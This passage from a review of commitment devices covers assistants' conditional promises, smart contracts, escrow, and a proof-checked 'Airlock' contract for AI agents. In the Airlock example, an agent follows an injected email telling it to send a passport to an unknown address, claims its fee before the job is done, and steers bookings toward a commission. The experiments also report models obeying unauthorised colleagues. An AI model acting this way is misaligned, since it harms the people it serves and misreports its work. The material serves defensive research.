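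*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, examines further problems that arise after an assistant has made a conditional promise. In a simulated office chat, an assistant promises a worker that it will do something once a condition is met, such as book a room once the agenda is final. Other messages follow, and in some versions somebody tells the assistant not to do it. Only the worker, or someone authorised by the worker or by company policy, may cancel the promise.

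Smaller models tended to act even after the worker had cancelled. The smallest Qwen model tested did so 69% of the time, often after acknowledging the cancellation. Larger models tended to drop the promise when a colleague with no authority told them to. One larger Qwen model did so 89% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 83%.

A one-paragraph policy on who could cancel a promise led the larger models to check with the worker instead, but had little effect on the smaller ones. Wei and colleagues found that the smaller models needed a record of which promises were still in force. When the agents kept this record themselves, four of the five models tested stopped acting on cancelled promises.

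When the worker cancelled and a colleague then told the assistant to go ahead, most models obeyed the colleague. Many also ignored the condition and acted at once, without waiting for the event that was supposed to trigger the action. These failures give some support to Dafoe and colleagues' view that conditional commitments are hard because they involve a more complex pattern of behaviour. But the experiment didn't test unconditional promises for comparison, and an assistant that promised to book a room on Friday could also forget or obey the wrong person.

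### How the experiments cover the four classes

The next table places the mechanisms in the four classes. It leaves out repetition, reputation and public announcements, which bind nobody.

| | **Unilateral** | **Multilateral** |
|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional** | An assistant's promise to act at a set time | Joint plans for learning agents |
| **Conditional** | Mediators; programs that others can read; an assistant's promise to act after an event | Payment contracts; contracts to pay for another player's moves |

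None of these studies compares all four classes in one design. Zhu and colleagues come closest, since their Prisoner's Dilemma experiment includes joint plans, contracts and a mediator. Joint plans did best, the better version of the mediator came second, and contracts failed. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, contracts did better than mediators. The ranking therefore depends on the agents and on how the researchers build each mechanism. Neither experiment isolates the effect of consent or of a condition.

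The biggest gap is in unilateral unconditional commitments. The only examples are assistants' promises to users, and no experiment lets an agent visibly give up an option before another agent moves. Dafoe and colleagues expected this class to be the easiest to use, and theory predicts that it would work in the trust game and the stag hunt. It would therefore be a natural addition to a benchmark that already includes both games.

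Many of the results also come from models that their developers have since replaced, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 (replaced by the GPT-6 family), Qwen3, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4. Newer models may well use commitment devices more competently, since the weaker models in these experiments often wrote poor contracts or forgot their promises, but they would not necessarily cooperate more without such devices. In CoopEval, only the oldest model often cooperated when nothing gave it a reason to.

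## Commitment devices and pledges in use

In most of the experiments, a computer tracked what every player did and carried out every promise. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to build a device that does this. Any commitment needs a clear duty and a means of enforcing it. A conditional commitment also needs a precise statement of the condition and a reliable way to observe whether it holds. If Dafoe and colleagues are right that conditional commitments are much harder to construct, most of the extra difficulty should come from defining and observing the condition.

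### Stating the condition

Researchers who design software agents often write a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, condition, duty), meaning that the debtor owes the creditor the duty if the condition holds. In *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, Singh (2008) treats an unconditional commitment as the special case in which the condition is "true". The same notation therefore covers both the conditional and unconditional rows of Dafoe and colleagues' table.

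Singh's *Service-Oriented Computing* (2019), a set of lecture slides, follows a buyer who promises to pay if the seller delivers some goods. The commitment starts as

C(Buyer, Seller, goods, pay).

What happens next depends on both parties:

- If the goods arrive, the commitment becomes C(Buyer, Seller, true, pay), and the buyer now has an unconditional duty to pay.
- If the buyer pays, the commitment is satisfied.
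- If the goods arrive and the buyer never pays, the buyer has violated the commitment.
- If the goods never arrive and the buyer never pays, the commitment expires, and nobody has broken it.

In practice, a buyer's commitment to pay needs a deadline, because nobody can observe that the buyer will never pay. *Cupid* (Chopra and Singh, 2015) presents a language for writing commitments that a database can track, including rules for writing them so that a violation or expiry will show up within a finite time.

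When both parties set conditions, both commitments can also expire without either party breaking its word. Suppose the seller promises to deliver if the buyer pays, written C(Seller, Buyer, pay, goods), and the buyer promises to pay if the seller delivers. Singh notes that such pairs are common in business. If each party waits for the other, both commitments expire. Similarly, two players who each promise to cooperate if the other does can both defect without breaking their promises.

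When a condition has several parts, it can also be unclear whether they must be met at the same time. In another of Singh's examples, a pharmacy commits to deliver medicine if the customer pays and shows a prescription. This could mean that both must happen at the same moment. A customer who shows the prescription on Monday and pays on Tuesday would then have no claim to the medicine, even though one would expect only payment to remain after Monday.

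Chopra and Singh show how much a simple promise can leave out. Their merchant wants to promise delivery to customers who pay, and each attempt to write this down reveals a new problem:

- "If payment occurs, delivery will occur" does not specify the item or the price.
- If the promise covers every price and every item, a single payment obliges the merchant to deliver everything.
- If it covers "some item", the merchant can deliver anything.
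- If the item delivered must be the one paid for, the customer can choose any item and name any price.
- If the payment must match an offer the merchant has made, the merchant controls the terms again. Each offer and payment also needs its own number, so that two identical orders create two separate duties.

The final version adds deadlines. The offer expires after ten days, and the merchant has to deliver within five days of payment.

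An unconditional promise to deliver a particular item by Friday would also have to specify the item and the date, but not the price, the offer or the link between each payment and its delivery. This supports Dafoe and colleagues' explanation that conditional commitments involve a more complex pattern of behaviour. But merchants make conditional promises constantly, and once someone has worked out the wording, others can reuse it.

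Language models may make the writing easier. *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (2025) proposes agents that translate what people say into formal commitments. A team leader tells a coding agent that she will review its pull request, a proposed change to the software, in the next 24 hours. The agent records this as

C(TeamLead, CodingAgent, PR_Submitted, Review_Within_24h).

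If she misses the deadline, a second commitment takes effect, such as passing the review to someone else. The translation is also risky because the leader stated no condition, but the formal version makes her duty depend on the change being submitted. Her 24 hours might run from the submission or from when she spoke, and an agent that chose wrongly would record a promise she had not made. A formal version can still be worth having, since Wyse and colleagues' agents did better with contracts in code than in plain language.

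### Escrow and smart contracts

Escrow is an old solution for when a buyer and seller each wait for the other to act first. The buyer deposits the price with a third party, who pays the seller if the goods arrive and otherwise returns the money. If the goods are worth 10 to the buyer and cost the seller 6, each gains 2 from trading at a price of 8.

The arrangement depends on how well the third party can tell whether the goods have arrived. Let *t* be the probability that the third party pays after a real delivery, and *f* the probability that it pays after a false claim. The seller earns 8*t* − 6 on average by delivering and 8*f* by falsely claiming delivery, so it delivers only if *t* − *f* is more than ¾. If the third party accepts more than a quarter of false claims, the seller does better by sending nothing, even if every real delivery leads to payment.

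A smart contract replaces the third party with a program that carries out the terms automatically when its input data meet the conditions. *Violable Contracts and Governance for Blockchain Applications* (Singh and Chopra, 2018) cites the vending machine as an early example. The machine is also a unilateral conditional commitment, since its owner can install it without anyone's consent and it then sells to anyone who inserts the right coins.

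Most smart contracts today run on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly so that no single party can change it. The contract's program is public, and the parties can give it control of money that exists on the blockchain. This solves much of the enforcement problem, but observing events outside the blockchain is still difficult. For example, the computers that keep the Bitcoin record can verify a payment in bitcoins, because bitcoins exist only in that record, but they cannot verify that a parcel has arrived.

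A smart contract that depends on such a fact needs an outside service, called an oracle, to report it. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) point out in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that technical methods can establish where a report came from and how a system processed it, but the report's meaning still depends on its source. For example, a courier's signed message proves that the courier reported a delivery, but the buyer may still have received an empty box.

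Automatic enforcement also makes mistakes in the terms more damaging. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. According to Singh and Chopra, an attacker exploited a flaw in its program and in the underlying system to take about $50 million. Enough of Ethereum's participants then agreed to a fork, a new version of the record that undid the theft. Individuals and small groups could not override the contract, but a large enough group could, even though the contract was meant to be a hard device, which nobody can override.

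Singh and Chopra say such failures occur partly because it is impossible to establish that a program in a fully general programming language is correct. This claim is too strong. People can prove that particular programs are correct, although no procedure can determine correctness for every program.

Their alternative is a contract that the parties can break. It sets out each party's duties, and a program compares these with recorded events to detect violations, but nothing forces anyone to comply. In their example, a hospital forbids its nurses to share a patient's data without consent. A nurse shares the data anyway in an emergency because the patient cannot consent. The system registers a violation, which triggers the hospital's own commitment to investigate, and the hospital may then reward the nurse instead of punishing him.

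This approach copes better with situations that the contract's drafters did not foresee. But detecting a breach changes behaviour only if detection has consequences.

### Attacks on the device

The people who run a commitment device may also exploit it. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* describes how this happens on blockchains, where users submit transactions and a "block producer" decides their order. The producer can see what users have committed to do, simulate the result, and insert its own transaction just before or after theirs. Suppose a user commits to buy an asset at any price up to 110 while it is on sale for 100. The producer can buy it first for 100 and sell it to the user for 110.

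An auctioneer can do something similar if the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. If the two highest bids are 100 and 60, the auctioneer can add a false bid of 99, and the winner pays 99 instead of 60.

These cases qualify the theory of programs that read each other. Being able to predict another agent can help agents cooperate, but when only the device's operator can see everyone's commitments, the operator can take much of the gain from cooperation.

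The other participants can also attack the device:

- **Bribery:** agents that don't want to reveal their programs may ask a mediator to vouch for them. The mediator can then take bribes to give false reports, because no single agent can prove that it cheated.
- **False information:** agents can misreport what they have seen or what they want, so that the device enforces the agreement on the basis of false facts.
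- **Blocked messages:** an agent can overload the network so that the mediator never receives the other agents' commitments.

In the escrow example, a seller who gets paid without delivering earns 8 instead of 2, so it could offer the third party almost 6 to falsely certify delivery.

One protection is to monitor operators and penalise those caught cheating. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* reports that most systems in use in 2023 relied on this method. It fails when an operator can gain far more than usual from a single breach. An operator that has a 50% chance of being caught and losing a deposit of 100 expects to lose 50 by cheating. This deters it from cheating for a gain of 6, but not 60. In one incident, attackers exploited a similar imbalance in payoffs and caused a loss of $20 million.

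The other protection is a cryptographic proof that the device ran the right program. In 2023, producing such a proof required too much computing for most uses. Even for a neural network the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, it made the computation take 10 to 20 times as long.

Secure hardware provides a check that takes less computation. It runs a program in an isolated part of the processor and produces evidence of which program is running, a method known as remote attestation. *Conditional Recall* reports that this reduces performance by at most about 7% on Nvidia's Hopper chips. This makes it practical to check a large AI model's program. However, the parties have to trust the hardware itself, and researchers have extracted secrets from secure hardware, for example by timing its use of memory.

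### A contract that requires a proof for every action

Ciliberto and colleagues propose a device that holds AI agents to a contract when they use tools such as email and payment services. The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which controls its only access to these tools. Before each use of a tool, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action will keep the contract, whatever happens as a result. The Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof and performs the action only if the proof is correct. The agent may find it difficult to produce a proof, but checking one is easy, so nobody has to trust the agent.

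In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract has these terms:

- The agency's agent may commit at most €2,000 for the trip, including fees.
- It may send the family's passport only to the designated consulate.
- It may book only hotels with a rating of at least 7 out of 10. The rating comes from an AI model and a prompt that both parties choose when they sign.
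- The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's fee of €300. It pays the fee once the agent has booked all three nights and obtained the visa, and refunds it if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass.

The agency's agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, and a second request returns the same recorded 5. The agent then gets a rating of 8 for the Hotel Aurora and books a night there for €900.

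Next, the agent reads an email with instructions to send the passport to an unknown address. It tries to do so, but the Airlock blocks the transfer because the contract doesn't allow that recipient. The agent also claims its fee while the visa is still pending, and the Airlock rejects the claim. Once the visa has arrived and all the nights are booked, the agent can prove that the job is complete, and the Airlock pays the fee without asking the family.

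The Airlock does not need to discover the commission or recognise the email as an attack, because in each case the agent would have to prove a false claim, which has no correct proof.

### What the agent has to prove

Let C(*s*) mean that a state of affairs *s* satisfies the contract, and let D(*a*, *s*, *s*′) mean that action *a*, starting from *s*, could lead to *s*′, either at the end or along the way. The agent may see only part of the current state. While the contract is in force, it must therefore prove two things about every state *s* that satisfies the contract and fits what it can see:

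- D(*a*, *s*, *s*′) holds for at least one *s*′.
- C(*s*′) holds for every *s*′ for which D(*a*, *s*, *s*′) holds.

The first requirement ensures that the tool's description covers the action. Without it, an action with no listed results would pass automatically, because there would be nothing to check. The second requirement means that no possible result breaks the contract.

After the booking at the Aurora, the agent has committed €900. If it proposes another booking that could cost up to €*m*, it has to prove that 900 + *m* is no more than 2,000. It can therefore commit up to €1,100 more, divided among the remaining nights as it likes. A fixed limit for each night would have been simpler to enforce but would have ruled out some combinations that fit the budget.

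The situation can change while the agent prepares its proof, so the proof must also cover a limited number of steps the Airlock may take in the meantime. Between the agent's actions, the Airlock itself acts to keep the contract, for example by ending it before the deadline.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the terms hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes. They do this by showing that the contract starts in a state that satisfies the terms and that every later action preserves them. They also prove that the Airlock pays the fee only if the job is complete, and that payment or termination begins by the deadline. These results hold even if the agent is hostile. They checked their proofs with Lean.

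Even with the guarantee, the family might not get its trip. An agent that cannot find the proofs it needs can do nothing, and after 30 days the family gets its €300 back.

The Airlock is a hard device in Dafoe and colleagues' terms. The travel contract is multilateral because both parties sign it, and the payment is conditional. A person could also make a unilateral commitment by using an Airlock to restrict their own assistant. A spending limit on the assistant would be close to the unconditional commitments in Renou's model, where players give up some actions and keep the rest.

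### What the parties still have to trust

The proofs rest on assumptions about the contract, the tools and the Airlock. These fall under the same three requirements as any conditional commitment.

| Requirement | What has to be true | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Statement** | The terms express what the parties want | The bookings meet every term, but their dates do not match |
| **Observation** | The descriptions of the tools cover everything they can do, and the records match the world | A hotel charges an unexpected fee |
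| **Enforcement** | The proof checker and the Airlock work correctly, and the agent cannot act outside the Airlock | The agent gets into an email account directly |

No formula defines a good hotel, so the parties agree to treat the model's rating as correct. Nobody can then dispute whether the condition holds. But a hotel could write its description to win a high rating, and the family could end up in a bad hotel without any breach of contract.

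Some of the assumptions can be proved, but others depend on outsiders, such as a payment provider that must respect its charge limits. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties record who is responsible for each assumption and what happens if it fails. Compensation could then cover part of a loss, but it would not restore the guarantee. The parties also use remote attestation to check which Airlock software is running, so weaknesses in secure hardware could affect them too.

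Isolation must also cover the agent's own AI model. If that model runs on another company's computers, the company receives whatever the agent sends to the model, even though every tool use has a proof.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* covers one agent under one contract and leaves the case of several agents that share resources to a planned second paper. It does not test whether people can write contracts that capture what they want, or whether agents can find the proofs quickly and cheaply enough. The design has no record of use. The paper gives good reason to think that enforcement need not depend on the agent's good will, but the parties must still do most of the work of stating and observing conditions.

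It also enforces threats and harmful agreements as reliably as useful ones, so Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that some contracts might require outside approval or disclosure.

Escrow and the travel contract both need the consent of two parties, which fits Dafoe and colleagues' guess that most conditional devices may be multilateral. The vending machine is an exception, and a few examples cannot show whether most devices follow this pattern. They do suggest a reason for it, which is that someone has to decide whether the condition holds, and each party will want a say in who that is. This problem does not arise with a vending machine, which only has to recognise coins, or with the National Popular Vote compact, because anyone can add up its members' electors.

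### AI developers' pledges in 2026

The public pledges that AI developers made in 2026 are worded as commitments, but there is little to enforce them. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February, it changed this policy so that it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

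On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and the company committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026).

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit noted in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

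The next table classifies these pledges using Dafoe and colleagues' definitions. The classification is this report's interpretation of the reported terms, and neither the companies nor Dafoe and colleagues made it.

| Pledge | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's pause, before February** | Unilateral, conditional | Depends on whether its safeguards are adequate |
| **Anthropic's pause, since February** | Unilateral, conditional | Also depends on its lead over competitors |
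| **Anthropic's embedded evaluators** | Unilateral, unconditional | Does not depend on what other companies do |
| **OpenAI's promise to match them** | Unilateral, possibly conditional | "Match" may mean only if Anthropic goes ahead |
| **The White House accord** | Multilateral, unconditional | Several companies accept the same fixed duties |

Anthropic's change shows that adding a condition can weaken a commitment. In the notation for software agents, the pledge went from

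C(Anthropic, public, inadequate safeguards, pause)

to

C(Anthropic, public, inadequate safeguards and significant lead, pause).

One of Singh's rules is that a commitment which holds under a broad condition also holds under a narrower one. The old pledge therefore included everything in the new one, and the change only added cases in which Anthropic does not have to pause.

Dafoe and colleagues consider a different kind of condition powerful. A promise to pause if competitors pause would give them a reason to pause. Under the new pledge, if a competitor level with Anthropic paused, Anthropic could continue until it had a significant lead. The old pledge, however, could have required Anthropic to stop while a less careful competitor overtook it. Competitors and the public might reasonably have doubted that Anthropic would stop, and the narrower new pledge may be easier to keep.

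The new pledge is also harder to check, because "adequate" and "significant" require judgement and a company cannot easily observe its competitors' unreleased models. The clearest evidence about enforcement is that Anthropic made the original pledge alone and could rewrite it without anyone else's agreement.

In August, Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This shows that a company may pause part of its work, but not that a pledge caused the pause, since a company can also pause without a pledge.

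Embedded evaluators would be better placed than outside observers to judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate. But they can enforce a pledge only if they have the power to stop work or if someone else acts on their reports. If OpenAI's promise is conditional, it becomes unconditional once Anthropic has let its evaluators in. Both pledges were less than a month old in early October, too recent to show whether the companies would keep them.

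The White House accord was even newer. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). If that role includes overseeing the accord, Clayton could draw attention to companies that ignore it, but the accord gives him no legal power to make them comply.

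The accord is multilateral in form because six companies signed it, but their signatures alone are not a commitment device. If each company can ignore its duties without penalty, the accord binds them little more than six separate promises would. It may still have some effect, as the common minimum did in Schmidt and Ockenfels' experiment even without enforcement. But people in that experiment often fell short of unenforced pledges, so the signatures are weak evidence of what the companies will do.
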